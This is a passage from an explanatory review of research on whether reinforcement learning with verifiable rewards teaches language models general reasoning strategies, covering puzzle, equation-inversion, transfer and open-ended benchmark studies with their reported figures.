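The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time, as in this simplified sequence:

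1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Each update extends the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors from an earlier probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe vectors. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but didn't control the moves, which is the weakness of relying on probes alone.

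The agent had trained only on 10×10 grids, but it could also use this search to solve a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. The rule for extending a route was therefore reusable, although the agent needed this change to apply it over such long distances.

### From Sokoban to language models

The Sokoban results show that a network can learn from rewards to search internally, without examples of plans. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, so it was not purely outcome-based. That penalty encourages short solutions, but it doesn't specify how to plan or which routes to consider.

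The network's design probably made this easier. It applies the same weights to every square, so a rule for extending a route in one corner works everywhere. This resembles the chain-following model of Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which practice on short paths improves every step on long ones. The repeated updates also give the network time to extend a route before it moves. A language model, by contrast, has no built-in grid and passes each token through a fixed number of layers.

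RLVR also starts from a pretrained network. If researchers found a planning mechanism in a language model after RLVR, they could conclude that RLVR created it only by showing that the base model lacked the mechanism, not just that the base model seldom used it. They would also have to disable the mechanism and show that planning got worse.

A language model may also have less need to search internally because it can write out its search, as Lee and colleagues' Countdown model did.

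## Does a model learn to reason from constraints or to guess answers that fit them?

A constraint problem, such as Sudoku or timetabling, has several unknowns, a set of values that each could take, and conditions that the values must satisfy together. A model can earn the reward by using the conditions to eliminate values until only a solution remains, or by proposing complete answers and testing them one by one.

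Knights and Knaves puzzles can be solved by reasoning from the constraints or by testing possible answers against them. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Zoey says "Oliver is not a knight", and Oliver says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave". If Zoey is a knight, Oliver must be a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement are then false, which makes the "if and only if" statement true, and a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, and because her statement is false, Oliver is a knight. A solver could instead test all four combinations against both statements. That is easy with two people, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra person and reaches 256 with eight.

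A model can also reason from some constraints and then guess. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), a study of a different training method, describes a model that misread a clue in a logic puzzle, narrowed the possibilities to two arrangements, and then picked one because the puzzle had to have a unique solution. The model's response mentioned contradictions six times, compared with once in a successful response, so words that suggest deduction don't reliably show that a model is deducing.

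### Logic puzzles with more people

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, each with three to seven people. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response.

| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 49% | 40% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
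| Accuracy after training | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 80% | 67% |

The model solved two-thirds of the eight-person puzzles without training on any. Its accuracy was lower than on smaller puzzles, but it had already started to fall at seven people, so these scores don't suggest that the model suddenly changed its method at the edge of the training range.

They don't show which method the model used, either. Testing 256 combinations in random order finds the solution after about 128 tries on average. The limit of 4,096 tokens allows about 32 tokens per try, which may be enough to reject a combination at its first contradiction. In one published response, the model correctly rules out a person being a knight "because it would lead to a contradiction", but it hasn't yet found one. It then supposes that another person is a knight, follows the consequences and checks every statement. Researchers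 could use a logic solver to measure how often the model draws unsupported conclusions like the first. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) points out that a solver can verify whether each intermediate deduction is valid and adds information.

To test for memorisation, Xie and colleagues altered the training puzzles. One alteration replaces a person's statement. If Zoey says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight" instead, both people turn out to be knaves, so a memorised answer would be wrong. The other alteration only reorders the statements. They combined the results into a score:

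memorisation = accuracy on training puzzles × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

A model that solves 90% of the training puzzles, but fails 20% of those after the change, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose while this score barely increased and sometimes fell. With RFT, accuracy rose only slightly and the score climbed quickly. However, the comparison put RFT at a disadvantage, because its training data came from the original model, which solved few of the larger puzzles, and included only the shortest correct responses. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the reinforcement-learning model hadn't memorised the puzzles than that RFT necessarily leads to memorisation.

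Relative to the starting model, the puzzle training also raised accuracy by 125% on past AIME questions and by 38% on questions from another American mathematics competition. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) object that single-attempt scores can't show whether the model solved new kinds of problems or only became more consistent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on four kinds of grid puzzle and measured its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, on 100 hard olympiad problems. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's puzzle solutions raised pass@32 from 16% to 23%, and reinforcement learning on puzzles raised it to 29%.

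They also used a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning. On the training puzzles, passages that made a tentative claim or abandoned an approach became 95–98% rarer during reinforcement learning, while the model solved many more puzzles. On the olympiad problems, these passages became 70–80% rarer, and chains of calculation and checking grew longer. The model seems to have moved from trial and error towards working straight through each problem. But making a tentative claim is often part of sound deduction, as when we supposed that Zoey was a knight. When the researchers added a bonus for unusual correct solutions, tentative claims and backtracking returned, and pass@32 reached 36%.

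### Right answers without a solution

A puzzle's final answer may show little about how the model found it, especially if the answer is a single number. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) therefore uses two tasks where the full solution can also be checked. In activity scheduling, the model must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. One simple method always works: go through the activities in order of finishing time and take each one that doesn't clash with those already chosen. The second task is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from the list. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606.

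Every problem had exactly one best solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on lists whose lengths were absent from training. Half of the problems included a hint that named a suitable method. The scheduling results below use the most common of 256 attempts:

| Training reward | Right number of activities | Right activities in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 0.4% |
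| Number only | 68% | 34% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% |

Rewarding only the number made the schedules themselves much better, which suggests that the model had learned something about constructing them. Alam and Rastogi doubt that it had learned the standard method. The trained models usually began with a list of activities that they described as sorted, but even with the exact-sequence reward, that list was completely correct in only 2% of responses. (They also give a pass@256 of about 60% for exact sequences, which is incompatible with a majority vote that is right 72% of the time.)

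This measure is too strict to settle the question. If the model swaps two activities that both clash with the schedule, the list is wrong but the schedule is unchanged. The longest correct stretch also covered about half of the list on average. Still, the sorting was far less reliable than the schedules. When the researchers rewarded only correct sorting, the model submitted the whole sorted list as its schedule, including activities that overlapped, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

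On the subsequence task, when only the number was rewarded, the model learned after a few updates to state a length without writing out its reasoning. It gave the right length more consistently than before training, but it remained poor at finding the subsequence. A small reward for format kept the responses long, and all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

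The researchers also tried to predict the model's answers from features of the list, such as its length and how often the values rose. These features explained none of the variation in its answers before it was trained for the number, and 74% afterward. They take this as a sign that the model was using superficial rules of thumb. But some of the features were themselves approximate solutions, so they would also predict a perfect solver's answers. The model's missing reasoning and wrong subsequences are stronger evidence that it was estimating.

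Requiring a stricter answer makes it harder for a model to estimate. Rewarding the exact subsequence raised the share of correct subsequences from about 8% to 42%. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. It pairs each solvable set with an unsolvable one and measures whether a model can tell them apart. A model that guesses at random gets both right only a quarter of the time.

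In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) instead changed the reward for such questions. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored slightly below −1, so random guessing scored below 0 on average. The model also got a point for correctly translating the conditions into a formula for a solver. These changes improved the model's results on other kinds of logic puzzle, but the reward was no longer purely outcome-based, and the solver did the elimination.

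### Solving equations backwards

The model's method is easier to see in an experiment by Pang and Wang, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find several inputs that give a function's known output. One function shortens a string of digits by one. The first output digit is the remainder when the sum of the first and last input digits is divided by 5. The other output digits are the remainders when each middle input digit is divided by 5.

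Suppose the output is 31 and the input has digits a, b and c. Derivation starts by writing down what the function requires:

(a + c) mod 5 = 3  b mod 5 = 1

The second equation allows b to be 1 or 6. If c = 0, the first allows a to be 3 or 8. So 310, 810, 360 and 860 all work, and other values of c give more solutions.

Enumeration means guessing the whole input in numerical order, starting with 000, 001 and 002. It reaches its first solution, 013, on the 14th try. Random guessing would take 25 tries on average, because 40 of the 1,000 possible inputs work.

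Pang and Wang give an example with the same function and the output 424331344. A solution is still easy to derive by adding a 0 to the end, which gives 4243313440. This works because every digit of the output is already below 5. But a random ten-digit guess has only a 1 in 5⁹ chance of being a solution, or about one in two million.

In training, each problem asked for two inputs, and the outputs had four to six digits. The reward depended mostly on the share of requested inputs that the model got right, and slightly on format. After training, the model solved most problems with unfamiliar functions of the same kind by derivation, but it used derivation less than half the time on three harder tests. One had outputs of up to ten digits, one combined longer outputs with requests for more inputs, and one used inputs and outputs of different lengths. Asking only for more inputs did less harm,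 and accuracy stayed above 80% when a problem asked for three to six. In most failed responses on the harder tests, the model kept trying digits until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

The derivation figures come from a language model that classified each response and matched human labels on 96 of 100. But Pang and Wang counted responses that got stuck in repetition as enumeration, even if they started with valid derivation. Part of the apparent switch to enumeration may therefore be derivation that went wrong on longer problems.

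### Adding problems with only one solution

To encourage the model to derive answers instead of guessing, Pang and Wang used one-to-one functions, where each output has only one possible input, in half of the training problems. For example, a function might reverse the digits and add 1 to each. To invert 4829, the model subtracts 1 from each digit to get 3718, then reverses the digits to get 8173. A random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

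These new problems were less like the tests, which asked for several inputs, yet they helped on the tests. The table shows averages over three runs on the problems where input and output differ in length:

| Training problems | Accuracy | Responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Several solutions only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with one solution | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on problems like the original training set hardly changed.

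Pang and Wang ruled out some other explanations. Rewards on the mixed set lagged only at first and ended slightly higher, so the new problems weren't consistently harder. Adding the same number of multi-solution functions brought no improvement, so extra variety didn't explain the gain. They repeated the comparison with a different set of multi-solution functions, and the one-solution problems again helped most when the length changed.

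More frequent derivation probably explains only part of the gain, though. If all of the first model's successes came from derivation, its average score on the responses that used derivation was about 11% (5.3/48.3). At that rate, using derivation 93.3% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%, less than half the mixed model's accuracy. The mixed model must therefore also have become better at derivation, unless the problems on which the first model enumerated were much easier to solve by derivation.

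The result also depends on the choice of model. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 27.1% of the familiar kind of problem, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps. Pang and Wang excluded both because the first was too weak and the second too strong to show how the strategy develops. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found a similar dependence on the model in a test with questions about probabilities in causal networks. RLVR made models use a systematic method more often, but it was less effective when the task was initially too hard for them.

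### Bits per token

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how much each step narrows the search. They measure the information needed to find a solution as

D = log₂(number of possible inputs / number of correct inputs)

Solving the short problem, with output 31, requires log₂(1,000/40) ≈ 4.6 bits of information. The long problem, with output 424331344, requires about 20.9 bits. Solving the equation for one output digit leaves a fifth of the candidates, a gain of about 2.3 bits, so the short problem takes two such steps and the long one takes nine. A failed guess on the long problem removes only one of ten billion inputs. Because a response has a limited number of tokens, only a strategy that gains enough bits per token can solve the harder problems.

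They then connect this to the reward. An ideal algorithm credits each token with the amount by which it changes p, the model's chance of eventually succeeding from its current point in a response. If p starts at 20%, a useful equation raises it to 60%, and a mistake then lowers it to zero, the credits are +0.4 and −0.6. They add up to −0.2, which is the reward (0) minus the initial chance (0.2). GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but Pang and Wang prove that its average update has the same direction as one based on these separate credits, provided that groups are large and the cap on updates is removed.

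The proof applies to shortcuts too, because any token that makes reward more likely gets credit. How strongly training reinforces enumeration depends on how often it succeeds. On a five-digit problem with one solution, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so enumeration is very rarely rewarded. It is rewarded more often on problems with many solutions.

Pang and Wang tested the account by changing the original problems in two ways. One run cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, so the model needed more bits per token. The other banned certain digits in certain positions, which increased D. Both runs made derivation more common on the harder tests, but neither matched the overall accuracy of the model trained on the mixture.

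The theory predicts these results, but a simpler explanation also fits them. Both changes make enumeration fail more often in training, and GRPO weakens behaviors that are more common in failures than in successes. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the information gained in actual responses, which Pang and Wang leave to future work.

### When the model commits to a strategy

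Pang and Wang also trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether a response would use derivation or enumeration. Some functions lead to enumeration more often than others, so a probe could often predict the strategy just by recognising the function. Pang and Wang therefore compared each probe with one trained on strategy labels shuffled among problems with the same function and test.

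For the model trained only on problems with several solutions, the probe beat this comparison before the model had written any reasoning. For the mixed model, it did so only after the model had written its analysis of the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may start with a strategy already selected, while the mixed model chooses one after considering the problem.

However, a network processes the whole prompt, including the function's code, before it writes its first token, so the first model could have based an early choice on the problem. The mixed model also enumerated rarely, so its probe had fewer examples to learn from and may have missed an early signal.

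### More derivation, lower accuracy

Raising the share of one-solution problems from a quarter to a half and then to three-quarters made derivation steadily more common, but accuracy was highest at a half.

To find out why, Pang and Wang read the models' responses to 128 problems on which the models disagreed. The model with the most one-solution training made execution errors in 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the evenly mixed model. It also gave too few answers in 11.7% of its responses, probably because most of its training problems required only one.

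In one problem, the function keeps a running total of the digits, reduces it to its last digit at each step, and outputs the last digit of that digit's square. The target output was 119641. The model set up the right equations and solved the first few, but then wrote that it would solve the next ones "similarly" and guessed the rest, giving 102864. That input produces 119191, which has the wrong fourth and fifth digits. Finishing the derivation could have given 102189, which works.

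### When the rules change

A familiar strategy can also fail because the rules have changed, and a model then has to notice this and try something else. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with short text games in which a model must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Each obstacle has a usual tool, but sometimes the rule changes and another action is needed. The usual tool also fails 20% of the time by bad luck, so one failure isn't conclusive. If 5% of rules change, the probability that this one has changed after a single failure is

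0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%

It rises to 57% after a second failure and 87% after a third. A model that reasons from the evidence should therefore become more likely to switch with each failure. In 400 training runs, whether reinforcement learning taught the new action depended on how often the model tried it and won in the same attempt.

In *Witness* (2026), the model must discover a puzzle's rules by experimenting. The tests include rules absent from training and new combinations of familiar ones. On a private test that measures efficiency relative to people, reinforcement learning raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 2.1 to 5.4. This is some transfer, but from a very low base. Telling the model the rules added only 2.1 points to its score on the validation puzzles, whereas it raised Claude Opus 5's from 59.9 to 97.8. The smaller model therefore had trouble both finding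 the rules and acting on them.

### Having a strategy and using it

Pang and Wang's first model had a general method but often abandoned it on longer problems, where guessing was least likely to work. The model doesn't fit the choice between reusable strategies and narrow patterns, because its method was general but what it had learned about when to use that method was narrower.

An experiment like Zhou and Li's with Countdown openings could show how much of the failure comes from the model's choice to enumerate instead of derive. Researchers would give the model the first few equations of a derivation on problems where it normally enumerates. If it then found the solutions, it would be able to derive them but fail to do so without help. If it made errors or went back to guessing, its derivations would be unreliable on those problems. Their low accuracy when the length changed suggests that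 the model would solve some of the problems and fail on others. Training would then need to improve both the choice of strategy and its execution, and the mixture experiment shows that improving one can make the other worse.

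## Does training in one subject improve performance in others?

A model that learns from mathematics problems may also get better at programming, logic puzzles or conversation. How strongly such a gain suggests reusable strategies depends on how much the test differs from the training problems. Researchers can change a rule, such as the value of a playing card, or make the problems harder. They can switch to another subject with checkable answers, such as from mathematics to programming. They can also test open-ended work, such as giving advice or designing an experiment, where no program can check the result. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

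### Changing the rules of a game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks whose rules could be changed. In one, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the answer 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different one, such as 11 + 6 × 3 − 5.

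The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly right". The prompt always included the current rule.

Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already had some fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows results under the new rules. Card scores are the share of games solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

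| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but only by about 3 points in the card game. Fine-tuning lowered scores, which accounts for most of the gap between the two methods. Reinforcement learning helped more when only the scenery changed. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised the success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

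Letting the model retry answers that a verifier had marked wrong also helped. With up to ten tries, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points with only one. Reinforcement learning failed when it started from the raw Llama model, whose rambling answers the verifier couldn't score. It also couldn't restore a model's performance under the new rule after too much fine-tuning.

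### A fairer test of fine-tuning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning failed because the training prompts never varied. If every prompt gives a king the value 10, the model can ignore that part of the prompt.

Researchers tested a Qwen model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After fine-tuning on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when it was told to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The researchers then kept the instruction to use numbers but scored the old words as correct, and the success rate rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

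They then varied the names of the moves and the card values in the training prompts, and added written reasoning to the examples. These are the Qwen model's results on three changed tasks:

| Training | Sokoban with numbered moves | Cards with J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The same, with varied prompts | 89% | 7% | 1% |
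| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 80% | 86% | 26% |
| The same, with varied prompts | 98% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 69% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts fixed the Sokoban problem but barely improved performance on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule introduces numbers above 10, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the instruction. Written reasoning did improve performance on this rule. Reinforcement learning remained clearly better in one case, where a Llama model trained with it solved 37% of five-card games, compared with 23% for the best fine-tuning.

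The reasoning examples came from another Qwen model that had learned each game by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on a method that reinforcement learning developed or strengthened, but not that fine-tuning could have worked without reinforcement learning. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint for each training method by its average score on these same tests, which makes all the results somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

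*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of training data also affects transfer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average score on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem transferred less well, but GRPO had used eight rollouts per problem. Fine-tuning on the same number of correct rollouts as GRPO, about 39,000, came close to GRPO's result. Adding 98,000 wrong rollouts, to match GRPO's total, closed the remaining gap, perhaps because wrong solutions still contain many sound steps. Fine-tuning on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model, did better than GRPO.

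Hou and colleagues attribute this to the variety of solution methods in the data. Using an AI model, they identified 138 methods, most of them rare, and found that larger training sets covered more of the rare ones. Models fine-tuned on larger sets also used the rare methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them.

However, some of the scores probably reflect how the models presented their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7% and a model fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Since guessing would give about 10%, the fine-tuned model's low score can't be due to poor reasoning alone.

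Fine-tuning alone doesn't always match RLVR's gains on other tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 83% to 88% with RLVR but was 82% after fine-tuning alone. The model already formatted its GSM8K answers correctly before training, so better formatting can't explain the gain.

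### Harder problems and unfamiliar ideas

Changing a rule leaves the problem about as hard as before. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues made larger changes to mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on sets of 1,000 problems and tested it in three ways.

**Exploratory generalisation** means applying a known method to a harder problem, such as learning to count the rectangles inside an octagon and then counting those inside a 12-sided figure. In one set of logic puzzles, training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% on puzzles as difficult as those used in training, and the model also solved 83% of harder ones. In a summary also titled *OMEGA*, Dziri (2025) gives average gains of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. But the gains disappeared as difficulty increased. On the hardest of five levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy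 stayed at 3% even after training on all four lower levels.

**Compositional generalisation** means combining skills learned separately. For example, a model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then be tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In OMEGA, accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. Yuan and colleagues found a similar result with string functions when their model practised only on single functions. After it practised on compositions of two functions, it improved greatly on longer ones. The OMEGA training did not include combined problems.

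**Transformative generalisation** means abandoning a familiar method for a different one. In training, the model can find a polynomial's roots by listing every fraction that could be a root and trying each. A test problem might then be

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4 ≈ 0.196.

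On problems meant to require a new approach, accuracy was often still 0% after training. The only notable gain, 10 percentage points, came from easy variants where the old method still worked. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it by 30 points, from about 70%, on the kind that needed a new approach.

The theory of Cheng and colleagues would predict this, since the familiar method always earned the reward in training. Nothing in the training rewarded a change of approach, so the result doesn't show that outcome rewards can never teach a model to make one. Pang and Wang's mixture of inversion problems shows that a different choice of problems can make a model rely less on a method that scales badly.

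### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Transfer between subjects depends on the subject tested. In *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, collected 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models either on 3,000 problems from a single subject or on all six subjects together.

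Training on mathematics, programming or science improved the model's performance in the other two. The model improved at logic, simulation or tables only when it trained on that subject directly.

If mathematics training had taught a general method of reasoning, it should have helped with logic puzzles. The researchers' explanation is that mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, so the model already has many relevant skills. Reinforcement learning in one of these subjects could elicit those skills, making the model use them more reliably. For example, it might teach the model to write out every step and keep going until it reaches an answer, which helps in any subject where the model can already do most of the steps. In an unfamiliar subject, the model has fewer skills to elicit and has to learn the rest from problems in that subject.

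The pass@k results fit this account. On a type of logic puzzle that is rare in pretraining data, training extended the range of problems the models could solve. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 32 attempts per problem, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still solving more problems at 256.

The researchers assumed that logic was less familiar to the model, but they did not test this by varying its pretraining. Mathematics, programming and science all involve a lot of calculation, which could explain the cluster even if the model were equally familiar with every subject. The best support for the researchers' explanation comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who controlled the pretraining data and found that GRPO failed in a new setting unless the model had already seen simple problems from that setting.

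Difficulty also affected transfer. Training only on hard mathematics problems improved mathematics but lowered scores on easier tasks in other subjects.

### Learning from invented facts

Several studies from 2026 found that training on artificial problems can improve performance on real ones. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated logic problems with invented words for the properties, so that a model can't rely on facts it knows. In a version with ordinary words, Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, anything with both properties is a mammal, and no mammal is a bird. The model must pick the one statement that follows, such as "Alice is not a bird", from several similar candidates.

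The researchers varied the length of the proofs and the kinds of rules. The simplest problems used only "if–then" rules, and later versions added "and", "not", "or" and "for all". The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth D:

training steps ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest rules and 2.60 for the full set. Doubling the depth therefore required about twice as much training for the simplest rules and about six times as much for the full set.

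Training with the full set of rules carried over to other tasks, raising average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.7 points. These gains kept growing as training continued, whereas the gains from simpler rules levelled off early. Practice with "if–then" chains of any length therefore helped less than practice with more kinds of reasoning.

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on 10,000 questions about invented people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt contained short articles about everyone in the invented world, and the model had to connect facts from several of them. After training, the model improved on real questions that also required several facts. Its F1 score, which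 gives credit for partly correct answers, rose by between 56% and 131% of its starting value, depending on the benchmark.

The artificial questions were about people who didn't exist, so the model can't have learned any useful facts from them. As training went on, its responses to real questions also contained more correct intermediate answers, although only the final answer was rewarded. Fine-tuning on written solutions to the artificial questions improved performance on those questions but not on real ones. Reinforcement learning on real questions worked better than reinforcement learning on artificial ones, so the artificial training was only a partial replacement.

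Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of combining facts. The results are good evidence that the skill is reusable but weaker evidence that it is new, because ordinary text contains many examples of connecting facts. Both studies trained models on artificial problems and tested them on familiar subjects, which is the direction of transfer that the elicitation account predicts. Similarly, in the string-function experiment, practice at composition carried over to Countdown only if the model already had the basic Countdown skills. Transfer to a subject the model barely knew would be harder to explain by elicitation.

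### From grid puzzles to olympiad problems

The most detailed case of transfer from puzzles to mathematics is the OLMo-3 model that Maniparambil and colleagues trained only on grid puzzles. Three kinds of training contributed to its gains on 100 hard olympiad problems:

| Training so far | Olympiad pass@1 | Olympiad pass@32 | 2025 AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 34.0% |
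| Fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then plain reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 76.7% |

Each kind of training added 6 or 7 points to pass@32 on the olympiad problems, but fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement on the easier AIME problems. Even the final model failed about 97% of its individual attempts at the olympiad problems.

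Maniparambil and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3 before applying reinforcement learning because it initially solved none of the test puzzles, so there would have been almost nothing to reward. They took the example solutions for fine-tuning from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-3 almost never made a tentative claim or backtracked in its olympiad solutions. Afterwards, it averaged 2.0 tentative claims and 0.4 backtracks per solution. It therefore learned these habits by imitating a model whose developer trains heavily on mathematics. Although the puzzle training included no mathematics problems, the way of reasoning may still have come partly from mathematics.

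Plain reinforcement learning then cut backtracking to 0.08 times per solution, while the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking grew from 3.2 passages to 6.6. On the puzzles, the model's first approach was right more and more often, so abandoning it rarely helped. On olympiad problems, the first approach is often wrong, but the model had almost stopped backtracking there too.

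The novelty bonus favored correct solutions containing text that the fine-tuned model was unlikely to generate. For each correct rollout, the researchers took the 100 tokens to which that model gave the lowest probabilities and averaged how unlikely they were. They then compared this average with those of other correct rollouts on the same puzzle and raised or lowered the reward by up to 0.2. The reward was therefore not purely outcome-based, because it also depended on how the model reached the answer.

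The researchers argue that the bonus helped by restoring backtracking, but the evidence for this is weak. The two reinforcement-learning models solved 20 of the same olympiad problems. The model with the bonus solved another 16, and the model without it solved another 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Only 3 of the 24 correct solutions that the model with the bonus produced for those 16 problems contained the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for. The overall rise from 16% to 36% is much larger than the gap between the two models and harder to attribute to luck.

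### Open-ended work

A verifier can't score a conversation, so developers usually train chat models with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how training with each kind of reward affects performance in the subjects where the other is used. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge whether a model's replies to open-ended requests are better than a reference model's.

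| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, scored by a verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematics training with a verifier transferred only partly to conversation, producing 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

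Format alone doesn't explain the mathematics gains. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% with either kind of training, while correct reasoning in the wrong format was rare throughout. Training with the verifier did slightly better on the AIME, scoring 14.3% compared with 11.7% for conversation training. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may score good reasoning highly even without an answer key. The results also fit the elicitation account, since Qwen models have improved at mathematics under many different rewards. A run with random rewards would help to separate the two explanations.

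Chat benchmarks cover only a small part of open-ended work. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added longer, less clearly defined tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgment than at programming. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

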